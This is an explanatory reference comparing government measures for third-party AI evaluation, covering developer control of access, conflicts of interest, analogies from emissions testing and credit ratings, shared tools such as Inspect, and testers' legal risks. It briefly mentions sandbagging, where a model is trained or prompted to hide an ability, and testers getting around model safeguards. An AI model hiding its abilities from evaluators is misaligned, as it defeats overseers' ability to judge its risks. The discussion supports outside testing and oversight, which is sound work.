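# Policy measures for third-party AI evaluation, compared by their effect on new evaluators, evaluation quality and government oversight

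## Who tests AI systems from outside, and on whose terms

Third-party AI evaluation is the testing of an AI system, or of its developer's safety practices, by an organisation that is neither the developer nor owned by it. Developers also test their own models, usually with more staff and far better access than any outsider has. But when only the developer tests a system, the people who buy, insure or regulate it have to take the developer's word for the results. Governments that want more or better outside testing can fund evaluators, publish what they expect of developers, convene the parties, negotiate access to models, choose and pay evaluators, accredit them, or make evaluation compulsory. Each of these measures would change current arrangements, in which developers make most of the decisions.

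### What an evaluation is

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) uses "AI evaluation" to mean empirical work that establishes what a model can do, how safely it behaves and what risks it carries. Methods range from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

In June 2026, for example, the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR, 2026) tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 before its release. METR's staff gave the model 38 of their hardest software tasks through an API, which lets a program send requests to a model and receive its answers. They wanted to find an upper limit on the model's abilities quickly, but did not find one. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tried could solve, though it sometimes misread subtle instructions. METR still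 judged that the model could probably not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It relied on trends from earlier models and a little extra information from Anthropic to make that judgement.

METR did three jobs here that can be split between organisations. Developing an evaluation means choosing a risk, turning it into a testable question, and building the tasks and scoring rules. Conducting it means running the test on a particular model. Interpreting it means deciding what the scores imply about real-world danger. METR's difficulty with Mythos 5 was in development. It needed more hard tasks, and running the existing 38 more carefully could not make up for that. The Center for Democracy and Technology, in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want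 to know.

The jobs of developing and running an evaluation overlap. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that an evaluator may be unable to interpret a score without knowing in detail how the test was built. Some methods also have to be developed on the model being tested, such as repeatedly reworking prompts to draw out its best performance. The developer of such a test needs about as much access to the model as the evaluator who runs it.

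Dividing the work can also leave some participants with little control over it. Adan and colleagues describe a 2025 joint exercise in which several governments' AI safety institutes tested AI agents. Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and the main testing, and no document shows Kenya running a model. Across twelve African evaluation projects, the same researchers found that evaluators who designed a test without controlling the computers, funding and model access behind it were never more than partly independent. The sample is small and covers only projects with enough public documentation to study.

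### The parties

Frontier developers, which build the most capable models, matter most here. They are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a handful of others. A few private evaluators, mostly nonprofits, work around them, and each tends to specialize. METR studies what AI agents can do on their own and whether developers could lose control of them. Apollo Research focuses on deception by models, SecureBio on biological risks, and Transluce on methods for examining a model's internals as well as its answers.

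Governments also test AI systems. The UK AI Security Institute and the US centre CAISSI (formerly CAISI) have examined OpenAI and Anthropic models before release. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) credit this work with finding safety problems that the developers then fixed. This is some of the clearest evidence that outside testing has an effect.

Audit and consulting firms have a longer history with these companies, but they have mostly checked ordinary information security against established standards and have done much less on threats specific to AI models. Academics mostly rely on public access, sometimes with free usage credits that a developer or cloud provider can withdraw. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe a model also risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats.

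### Who decides access, timing, payment and publication

Developers mostly set the terms on which outsiders test their AI systems. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that frontier companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays, what the public sees and how people read the results. They work for evaluation organisations and have a stake in changing this, but other researchers report details that support their account.

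At the turn of 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators had only the access any customer has. They could send a model inputs and read its outputs, but they rarely if ever saw its training data, its internal workings or even basic documentation of its training. They seldom had more than a few weeks to test a model, and often had only days. They might also face tight usage limits, or the developer might update the model midway and invalidate their results so far. Nearly all testing took place under confidential contracts, negotiated anew each time, whose terms regulators and the public rarely saw.

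Developers vary more in what they publish about outside testing. Some name their testers and describe the work, while Google DeepMind often mentions such testing without naming who did it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites earlier studies of audits that were called "external" even though the developer had chosen the assessor, paid for the work, set its scope and sometimes kept a veto over unfavorable findings.

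One recent agreement has unusually public terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from November 2026, describes a six-week project in which Transluce's staff work on site and review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides whether to grant any requests for more access. Neither side pays a fee, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, but OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce has the right to tell readers which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions.

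That right has already proved useful elsewhere. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers move faster. That may well be true, but it is hard to see how a reader could check it. Developers also have a respectable case for some delay. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish. Attackers could exploit a weakness that has not been fixed. But the company with most to lose from a finding also makes the first judgement about what is too sensitive to publish.

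### Conflicts of interest

A developer that tests its own model has a stake in the result. Thurnherr and colleagues worry most about this when the results inform regulation. They add that the danger depends on how large the risk is and whether outsiders can verify the work.

Developers have an incentive to score high on some tests and low on others. On a benchmark that helps sell its product, a developer wants a high score. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites research in which third-party evaluations often produced substantially lower scores than developers had reported. It also recounts that the version of Llama 4 Maverick Meta entered on a public leaderboard was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released. Some of the gap in scores may have an innocent explanation, since developers often use unusual prompts and know best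 how to get good results from their own models. On a test for dangerous abilities, a developer would prefer a low score. Thurnherr and colleagues cite evidence that people can train or prompt a model to hide a particular ability, a practice known as sandbagging, but not evidence that developers have done so.

There is stronger evidence from aviation that self-testing can put pressure on the employees who do it. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people. Brundage and colleagues recount that Boeing had come to certify 96% of the aircraft's parts itself, through employees who were supposed to represent the regulator. In internal surveys, 39% of those employees perceived undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns.

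An outside evaluator has a milder version of the problem. It has no product to launch, but it may want the next contract and will almost certainly want access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues reasonably infer from these incentives that evaluators may feel quiet pressure to avoid findings that would annoy a developer. In one documented case, OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, and could see most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems did not know this, and the arrangement became public only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's performance. This does not prove that OpenAI's score was wrong, but nobody could judge the score properly until they knew who had paid for the test.

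Evaluators that refuse money from AI companies can still depend on them for access to models. METR is funded by donations and some public funding, has never accepted funding from AI companies, and declines donations from employees of frontier developers. But it uses large amounts of free model access from the companies it assesses, and it could hardly do its work without some kind of access. Anthropic, by contrast, is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better.

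### The Oxford Martin memo

In January 2025 Thurnherr, Trager and thirteen co-authors considered more generally who should do this work. Their memo, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares four ways of developing an evaluation.

| Who develops it | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| A government institute alone | Information security, independence, access to classified material | Expensive; does not help other evaluators to grow |
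| A government institute with contracted experts | Specialist knowledge, easier oversight, access to classified material | Expensive; takes coordination |
| Third parties, on grants | Growth of the field, replication, room to experiment | Less quality control and less public accountability |
| The developer | Expertise, low cost | Conflict of interest; less quality control and oversight |

The grants can come from governments, foundations or developers. Grouping these funding sources together is a weakness, because an evaluator funded by a developer's grant still has much of the dependence that outside testing is meant to avoid.

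Thurnherr and colleagues choose among the four by asking first who is capable of developing a given evaluation, and then which of the capable organisations is most suitable. Their nine criteria include expertise, the need for classified information, urgency, cost and the depth of model access required. They assign government the test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because that test may need secret data and deep access to the model. A human uplift study, which measures how much better people do at a task with a model's help, is suitable for testing whether a model helps someone use information that is already public. Such a study needs biologists but little secrecy or special access, so they would have governments fund several third parties, and perhaps also oblige developers to produce evaluations that others can verify.

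Thurnherr and colleagues hope that building a market with more competing evaluators would improve the tests. They also worry about relying on a government institute that could lose its budget and become a "single point of failure". They discuss twelve measures to attract more participants, improve incentives for quality and strengthen government oversight. For example, governments could publish testing software, support secure research access and give grants to academics. They could encourage shared standards and say which evaluations they expect. They could also clarify or temporarily take on evaluators' legal liability, accredit evaluators, negotiate with developers on their behalf, and require developers to report the evaluations they develop and run. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that it may make sense for governments to cover part of the cost of entering the field for two to four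 years, after which they could concentrate on oversight.

Almost all of this rests on reasoning rather than trials of the measures. The main evidence from practice comes from Stein and colleagues, who studied nine auditing regimes in other industries. They found that governments, or private auditors whom governments appoint, tend to do more of the work where risks are high and information is sensitive, though this makes auditing somewhat less efficient. Several people who wrote the memo also came from organisations that its proposals could benefit, including Apollo Research, SecureBio and the UK institute. The memo is about developing evaluations. Most of its measures also apply to conducting them, since access, liability and money constrain both jobs, but even an excellent test is of little use to an evaluator who has no model to run it on.

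### The market in 2026

Brundage and colleagues described the market around the start of 2026, drawing on published work and, where there was none, on their own experience, which for many of them meant working at the evaluators they described. The field was very small, with probably a few hundred people working full time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI, by their estimate. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20, while the UK institute had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Developers took part voluntarily and unevenly. OpenAI and Anthropic had lasting relationships with evaluators; Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent; and Brundage and colleagues knew of no third-party testing of Chinese models before release. Most evaluations tested a model once, for a few risks, and were not repeated when the developer changed it. Evaluators could not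 have supplied the most demanding kind of audit to every frontier developer at once, though Brundage and colleagues thought broad coverage at a more modest level was probably within reach.

By late 2026, outside evaluation had much more money behind it, and a few organisations had much deeper access. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies said they each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's, and listed SecureBio as another evaluator. OpenAI followed in November with access for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, although NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it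 won't be enough* (2026) described this access as much more restrictive than OpenAI had promised. Access was still considerably deeper than a year earlier, when Brundage and colleagues knew of only one staff interview in the deepest engagements on record. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six evaluators working inside OpenAI for four months.

So far the new access has gone mainly to established organisations, and the biggest new entrant is a large consultancy that one developer is paying. In November, Kalkar and colleagues still found that independent evaluation depended on the goodwill of a few companies. Public rules were only beginning to address this dependence. The developers that signed a White House accord in September promised to use outside auditors or evaluators, and Illinois will require yearly outside audits of large frontier developers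 starting in 2028.

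## What entry, quality and oversight mean, and how they conflict

A policy that brings in new evaluators may not improve evaluation quality, and may even lower it. A government that runs more tests itself learns more about AI systems but leaves less work for private evaluators. So it helps to treat entry, quality and oversight separately, and to define each precisely enough to measure.

### Entry

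A new evaluator enters the field when it carries out an evaluation that others rely on. The simplest sign is its first consequential engagement, meaning an evaluation whose result a developer, regulator, insurer or buyer uses to make a decision. Holding a grant, attending meetings or writing tasks for someone else's test does not count as entry. For example, writing tasks for the 2025 joint exercise would not, on its own, make Kenya's AI safety institute an entrant.

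Three numbers would describe entry fairly well: how many organisations have their first consequential engagement each year, how long they wait for it, and what share of all evaluation work goes to organisations in, say, their first three years. These measures can give different results. Accenture adds only one to the count of new evaluators, but it could use its budget to win a large share of the work. Average waiting times can also mislead, because they leave out organisations that gave up before finding work. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that 40% of new testing stations in New York's market for vehicle emissions tests left within a year and another 34% in the year after, so counting only the openings would have made that market look easy to enter.

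### Evaluation quality

An evaluation is valid if it measures what it claims to measure. For example, a benchmark of help with laboratory work should give higher scores to models that help people more in a laboratory, and researchers can check this with a human uplift study. Thoroughness is how hard the evaluator tried to find out what the model can do. If a second team with more time and better tools gets much better performance from the same model, the first team stopped too early.

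Candour is how fully the evaluator reports what it found, including failed tests, refused requests and doubts about its own methods. It is the hardest part of quality to measure because outsiders seldom know what an evaluator left out. A government could compare the private report with the published one, or plant a known flaw in a model and see whether the evaluator reports it.

Quality is harder to measure in AI evaluation than in other fields. Researchers can check a credit rating by waiting to see whether the company defaults on its debts, but waiting for a catastrophe is not an acceptable way to check a judgement about catastrophic risk. Customer satisfaction is not a good measure either. Bennett and colleagues use "quality" to mean whatever the customer values, and by that definition a garage provides high quality when it passes a car that should have failed, because the customer wants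 a pass.

### Government oversight

Oversight depends on what a government can see, check and act on. It sees more when it receives the full results of more evaluations, including unpublished ones. It can check an evaluation if its own staff, or someone it trusts, could repeat the work without the developer's permission. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest asking whether a public body would notice if an evaluation did not work, and how long that would take. The government's ability to act depends on whether it has the authority to require a fix or stop a release, and on how quickly it has done so in the past.

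A government has little oversight if it receives every report but employs nobody who can judge them. New York's motor vehicle department was much better able to oversee its emissions testing stations. In 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of them, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, but there were still signs of lenient testing across the state.

### When a new evaluator can afford to enter

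An evaluator has to spend money before it knows whether any developer will let it test a model. The condition below is this reference's own illustration of that problem and does not come from the literature. A new evaluator enters when

q × R ≥ F + L

Here q is the chance of getting both access and work, and R is the income from that work minus the direct cost of doing it. F is the fixed costs the evaluator pays in any case, such as core staff, secure computers and insurance. L is the expected legal costs.

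A hypothetical biosecurity evaluator, made up of a few biologists and engineers who have never worked with developers, has a one in five chance of getting work (q = 0.2), which would bring in R = $2 million. Its fixed costs are F = $300,000 and its expected legal costs are L = $50,000. Its expected income is 0.2 × $2 million, or $400,000, and its expected costs are $350,000, so it enters. If its chance of getting work fell below 17.5%, it would stay out.

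Even in the base case, a new evaluator has a four in five chance of losing its whole outlay, which a small nonprofit may not survive. A government could give a new evaluator $100,000 towards fixed costs, or promise it an extra $500,000 if it finds work. On average, the two are worth the same to the evaluator and cost the government the same, but an evaluator that finds no work is $100,000 better off with the grant.

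The value of q also depends on how many evaluators compete. If five equally good evaluators compete for one contract, each has a 0.2 chance of winning, as in the base case. A sixth would lower everyone's chance to about 0.17 and their expected income to about $333,000, which is too little to cover their fixed costs. If the government paid half of those costs, each evaluator would need only $200,000 in expected income, and ten could afford to compete. But only one would win the contract, so the subsidy would increase the number of applicants without increasing entry as defined above.

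| Measure | Term it mainly moves | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Public testing tools | F falls | Evaluators build less of their own software |
| Start-up grants | F falls | Public money covers some fixed costs |
| Legal protection | L falls | Evaluators face fewer claims and need less legal advice |
| Published expectations | q and R may rise | Developers may order more of the tests that government names |
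| Forums | q may rise | Newcomers meet the people who grant access |
| Brokered access | q rises | A public body bargains for evaluators that have little leverage |
| Choice and payment by an intermediary | q and R change | The developer no longer picks the evaluator or sets the fee |
| Accreditation | F rises; q rises for those who pass | Qualifying costs money but makes an unknown evaluator easier to trust |
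| Legal duties to be evaluated | q and R rise | Developers have to obtain evaluations that they might otherwise skip |

The condition omits a lot, most importantly how an evaluator's findings affect its chance of future work. If one unwelcome report lowered the biosecurity evaluator's chance of work from 0.2 to 0.15, its expected income would fall to $300,000 and it could no longer cover its costs. An evaluator in that position may be unable to enter the market and still be fully candid about its findings.

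### Whether competition makes testers better

Thurnherr and colleagues hope that more competition will bring better tests. Competition probably improves quality in most markets, because the customer wants a good product, but a company that pays for an inspection may mainly want to pass it.

Vehicle emissions tests are a clear example. New York State licenses private garages to run the tests and fixes the price. When Bennett and colleagues studied them, a test cost about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere. A garage therefore cannot win customers by charging less for tests. It earns far more from repairs than from tests, and motorists whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year.

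The researchers analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. They counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles and adjusted for each car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Each additional rival was associated with a rise of 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points in the pass rate. Only 7% of cars failed, so this rise amounts to passing about one in a hundred of the cars that should fail. The first nearby rival had about three times the average effect. The researchers roughly estimate that local competition accounted for at least 39,000 false passes over the four years.

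Several comparisons make it unlikely that garages with more rivals nearby simply see cleaner cars. Stations that serve only their owner's fleet, such as a city's police cars, have no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of rivals nearby. The effect of competition also depended on how easily a mechanic could cheat. The test reads fault codes from a car's onboard computer. A mechanic can wipe the codes, but this also resets some of the car's self-checks, which finish only after a lot of driving. The rules allowed cars from 1996 to 2000 to pass with two unfinished checks and newer cars with only one, so older cars were easier to pass falsely. Each extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones.

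Competition affected new stations more than established ones. An extra rival raised an established station's pass rate by about 0.07 points and a new station's by about 0.29. New stations with no rivals nearby were stricter than established ones. This suggests that newcomers may start out strict and relax when they have to compete for customers, which is a problem for any policy that relies on new evaluators to raise standards. The number of rivals was not random, however, and Bennett and colleagues accept that they cannot definitively show cause and effect.

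### Credit ratings after Fitch's growth

Credit rating agencies are more like AI evaluators than garages are. They make expert judgements about a future event, and the companies they rate usually pay them. Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), long dominated the business, and regulators hoped that more competition would improve it. A third agency, Fitch, increased its share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares industries where Fitch grew faster with those where it grew more slowly.

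They found that between 1995 and 2006, the two older agencies' ratings were worse in three ways where Fitch had a larger market share. First, the ratings were higher. When Fitch's share was one standard deviation (about 14 percentage points) larger, roughly one company in five was rated one step higher, or one in nine after stricter statistical adjustments. Second, the ratings explained less of the variation in bond yields, the returns investors demanded for holding the debt. Third, S&P's ratings were worse at predicting default. Companies with a "junk" rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with an investment-grade rating where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

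Becker and Milbourn think reputation is the most likely explanation. An agency that expects large profits for years has good reason to protect its reputation, and a rival that reduces those profits weakens that reason. They mostly rule out the simpler explanation, that companies choose the most lenient agency, because Moody's and S&P rated nearly all these bonds whether or not the company wanted them to.

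This result is less secure than the one for garages. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) reexamined it, controlling for unobserved differences between industries, and no longer found a relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers ratings of government debt from 2000 to 2016, found that ratings by S&P and Moody's were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. Competition may well have lowered the quality of ratings, but the effect seems to depend on who the competitor is.

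### When more evaluators do help

Stock analysts are the best counterexample. Their forecasts of companies' earnings tend to be too optimistic, partly because their employers want business from the same companies. *Competition and Bias* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2010) used 15 mergers between brokerage firms as a natural experiment. A merged firm often had two analysts covering the same stock and dismissed one, for reasons that had little to do with how biased the other firms' analysts were. This happened across 948 stocks. Losing one analyst increased the average forecast's optimism by 0.15% of the share price, on top of a typical bias of about 3%. The effect was much stronger for stocks that five or fewer analysts covered.

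Two mechanisms could explain this. A larger group of analysts is harder for a company to keep quiet. It is also more likely to include at least one who will resist pressure from the company, and once that analyst publishes bad news, the others can hardly ignore it. For example, in October 2007 Meredith Whitney, then a little-known analyst at a smaller firm, warned that Citibank might go bankrupt, and analysts at other firms then published bad news too.

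Many analysts can cover the same stock at once without the company's permission, whereas a motorist picks one garage. Investors pay for the analysts' work, at least indirectly, and can soon see whether a forecast was right. A motorist, by contrast, wants the garage to pass the car, and it may take ten years to find out that a rating was wrong.

Who pays a rating agency seems to explain part of the quality of its ratings, but not all of it. Xia (2014) found, in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, that S&P's ratings became more responsive to credit risk after Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, began rating the same companies. Yet Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, found that S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. So an agency is not necessarily competent just because its payers want accurate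 ratings. An experiment with environmental auditors in Gujarat, India, showed that changing who selects and pays an inspector can still matter a great deal.

More competition also seems to help more when there is very little to begin with. Becker and Milbourn cite research finding that ratings of insurance companies became more informative when a second agency entered the market. This fits the evidence on stock analysts, where losing one mattered most when there were few.

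Third-party AI evaluation today has some of each pattern. There are few evaluators, so another one may well find something that the others missed. But developers mostly decide who tests their models, and a mistaken judgement about a rare disaster could go unnoticed for years. Developers do have more reason than motorists to want accurate results, since they may suffer when their models cause harm, and they have fixed problems that outside testers found. On balance, more evaluators should improve quality if several can test the same model and publish what they find, and if none of them needs the developer's goodwill to get the next job. If each developer instead picks one evaluator from a growing list, the evidence from garages suggests that quality may fall.

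### When governments do the testing themselves

In other industries, governments have faced the same choice between inspecting companies themselves and leaving inspections to private inspectors. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine such regimes. Eight were American: aircraft safety, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, and cybersecurity for nuclear plants, defence contractors and power grids. The ninth was the European Union's regime for large online platforms.

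They divided every audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it, and recorded who did each part. They then scored each industry for "criticality", which combines the possible harm to outsiders, uncertainty about the risk, the cost of verifying a company's claims and the sensitivity of the information. They based the scores on rough proxies, such as using the length of the international standards and the share still in draft to measure uncertainty about the risk.

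Public bodies did more of the auditing where criticality was high and a few companies dominated the market. In aviation, they took a large part in all three stages. For radio devices, where there are many products and less potential for harm, private auditors collected and judged the evidence while the public body supervised them. From this pattern, Stein and colleagues conclude that a government should first ask how critical an AI audit is, then who has or could efficiently build the staff, skills and access for it, and only then choose the auditor.

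For AI, they therefore propose that public bodies take part directly in tests of critical risks that involve sensitive information and access to a model's internals. Private firms under public supervision would do most audits of company governance and security, and would run standard benchmarks that need only a model's answers.

US public bodies had about 1,800 people working on aviation audits and 1,200 on medical device audits, but fewer than 30 on audits of company accounts. Scaled to the size of the US generative AI industry in 2024, the aviation figure would be 600 to 900 people and the medical device figure 100 to 200. Stein and colleagues conclude that a large jurisdiction may need hundreds of staff for AI audits if AI remains both critical and concentrated, though they call these estimates rough.

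The study describes who does the work in each industry but does not measure how well the arrangements perform. It assumes that a regime tends to be effective when the auditor suits the conditions. Aviation is a reason to be careful with that assumption. It ranks among the industries with the most public involvement, but before the 737 MAX crashes Boeing's own employees were doing much of the certification work. A regulator can be formally responsible for an inspection and still see little of it directly.

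### Where the criteria pull apart

Public testing can also crowd out new evaluators. If a government institute took half of the work open to the hypothetical biosecurity evaluator, and the evaluator's chance of a contract fell to 0.1, its expected income would drop to $200,000 and it would not enter the market. That loss may be justified for tests that need secret data, but it is probably a waste for tests that need only biologists and ordinary access.

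Conversely, large numbers of evaluators are hard to supervise. Thurnherr and colleagues would still help new evaluators first and turn to oversight later.

The industry cases suggest a different order. According to Stein and colleagues, public bodies in aviation, medical products and nuclear cybersecurity first learned from continued access to companies' information. They could then write more standard guidelines, which over time let private auditors take on work that public bodies had done. Several people worked on both papers, so the difference may be one of emphasis more than a dispute. But new garages were the quickest to relax their standards under competition, which is a reason to build oversight capacity before many new evaluators enter.

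### Evidence grades

Few of these questions have a settled answer, and the evidence comes from very different places. This reference therefore gives each of its judgements one of four grades:

- Measured in AI evaluation: researchers compared results with and without a measure, or before and after it, among AI evaluators.
- Measured in another field: researchers made such a comparison elsewhere, for example among garages or rating agencies, and applying it to AI takes a further argument.
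- Documented cases only: there are good records of what happened in particular instances, but no comparison with what would have happened otherwise.
- Reasoning only: the judgement rests on an argument about costs or incentives.

The link between competition and quality has been measured in another field, where competition raised quality in some results and lowered it in others. The nine industry regimes count only as documented cases, even though they have been scored and ranked, because nobody measured whether they worked. The entry condition and the table of terms are based only on reasoning.

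A grade describes the kind of evidence, not how much confidence it deserves. For example, one well-documented case at a frontier developer is better evidence than 28 million emissions tests when the question is whether developers redact what evaluators most want to publish.

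## Public tools, grants and legal protection for evaluators

A government can lower the cost of evaluation, without judging who does it, by giving away software, paying for staff and computing time, and reducing the risk of lawsuits. The hypothetical biosecurity evaluator needed at least a 17.5% chance of getting work to justify entering the market. Free software and a grant that together saved it $100,000 would lower that threshold to 12.5%. Legal protection that removed its $50,000 of expected legal costs would lower it further, to 10%.

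Lower costs help most with models that are already public, where a tester needs little more than an account and some confidence that using it is safe. Evaluators still have to negotiate access to unreleased models.

### Inspect and shared software

To run a test, an evaluator needs software that sends each task to the model, lets the model use tools such as a command line, records what it does and marks the result. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is a free framework for this work. An Inspect test combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset holds the tasks, usually with the right answers. The solver sets how the model works through a task, which might take one prompt or many steps with tools. The scorer marks the result against the stored answer or uses another model to grade it. The evaluator can run the same test on different models.

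The biosecurity evaluator could use Inspect to ask a model 200 questions about failed laboratory experiments. The evaluator would still have to pay biologists to write the questions and answers, but could skip much of the engineering.

The institute made Inspect public in May 2024 and has since added a guide to its working methods, described in *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. Pepy.tech's *inspect-ai* page had recorded 115.5 million downloads by mid-2026, including 3.7 million in 30 days. The number of users is certainly far smaller, because the count includes downloads by automated systems that reinstall the software whenever a programmer changes code.

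The evidence on whether Inspect helps new evaluators enter the field is limited to documented cases, and these show established evaluators saving effort. Apollo Research reports in *Apollo is adopting Inspect* that it had run tens of thousands of test samples on its own framework, which it dropped after a three-month trial of Inspect, partly to avoid duplicating other people's work. According to the UK AI Security Institute, more than 50 contributors had added to Inspect within months of its release. The maintainers of Inspect Evals, a library of ready-made tests, say in an appeal for charitable funding on Manifund that the UK institute, its US counterpart and METR also use the library. No recorded newcomer depended on Inspect for its first consequential engagement.

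Shared software can also spread mistakes. If a scorer in a common library marks a correct laboratory protocol as wrong whenever the model gives a quantity in unexpected units, five evaluators who use it will all report that the model is less capable than it is, and their agreement will look like confirmation. But any of the five can read the code and fix it, and a second team can repeat the first team's test exactly. Sharing is probably good for quality when the software only sends prompts and keeps records. Sharing the questions and the marking is riskier, because every evaluator may then overlook the same danger. Developers can also train on published questions, deliberately or not. A government that pays for a common framework should therefore also pay several teams to write competing tests for it. These judgements about quality are based on reasoning alone.

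Free software also does not bring in people who think differently. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that evaluators and developers' staff share social networks and ideas about AI risk, which could produce a "monoculture". Teams from this group could each write their own tests and still choose the same risks to study.

For government oversight, the main gain is that officials can check outside work more easily. The UK institute runs many of its own evaluations on Inspect, so it could repeat an outside evaluator's work with little extra effort if it had the test files and access to the same model. This claim also rests on reasoning alone.

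### Research accounts, computing time and money

Evaluators with free software still need access to a model to test. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, proposed a "researcher API". A developer would give model access to a university or nonprofit, which would decide which researchers could use it. Each institution would have its own keys, the codes that identify an account, so the developer could trace any misuse to the institution responsible. Meta had already shared social media data through the University of Michigan in this way.

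The aim is to make access depend less on whom a researcher knows. Longpre and colleagues say researchers have a strong impression that contacts at OpenAI helped people get into its access programmes. They acknowledge that a developer could still choose only a few partner institutions and leave out its critics. They suggest that the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a US programme that shares computing power and data with researchers, should help pick the partners.

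Even a free account may not give evaluators enough access. Researchers often want the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words and a copy of the model from before its safety training. Where a developer is unwilling to share such material, privacy-preserving tools can help. The evaluator sends its analysis to a secure system, which runs it on the protected data or model and returns only the results. Kalkar and colleagues point to the "data vaults" in the European Union's Digital Services Act, which restrict copying and storage. Because an evaluator who cannot explore the material freely may miss problems it did not think to ask about, such tools seem better suited to checking specific claims than to searching for unknown faults.

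Public grants can pay for what software and accounts don't provide. *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, argued for training evaluators and for public datasets and computing power. An evaluator checking whether a system discriminates against certain groups, for example, may need test data that few organisations hold. One developer also told the agency that talent was concentrated inside private AI laboratories, which makes staff expensive for everyone else.

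The largest recent US proposal, the Great American AI Act, would spend mostly on government. Members of Congress Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released it as a discussion draft in June 2026. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions, Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026), it would authorise $100 million a year for CAISSI, whose appropriation at the time was $15 million. The money would cover the centre's own testing, its standards and the licensing of private evaluators.

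The bill described in the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* would help outside evaluators mainly by giving them access to resources rather than money. It would establish the National AI Research Resource in law and open its data and computing power to researchers and small companies. It would also set up testbeds with the national laboratories, though users would have to reimburse the laboratories unless the Commerce Secretary waived the charge. The bill's prizes and grants for new benchmarks are for measuring how well AI can automate jobs.

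Anthropic and Accenture plan to invest an average of at least $400 million a year, four times what the draft would authorise for CAISSI. A new nonprofit will have to hire from the same small pool of people. AI developers also supply some of the credits that NAIRR gives out, so a grant of computing time may leave the recipient dependent on the companies it studies.

Grants very likely make it easier to start an evaluation organisation, but any claim that they lead to work people rely on rests on reasoning alone. They should improve evaluation quality most when recipients can test the same public model at the same time without asking its developer. A government could cheaply improve its oversight by requiring grant holders to send it their full results, including failed tests.

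### What testers risk in law

Someone who tests a public AI system without an agreement can lose their account or be sued. Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven developers and found that the terms of service commonly prohibited what testers do, such as getting around a model's safeguards. They knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Co-author Reid Southen, an artist, had helped show that Midjourney's image generator had what he called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. A suspension can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in lost fees, and the company also blocks the credit cards and email addresses needed to open a new account.

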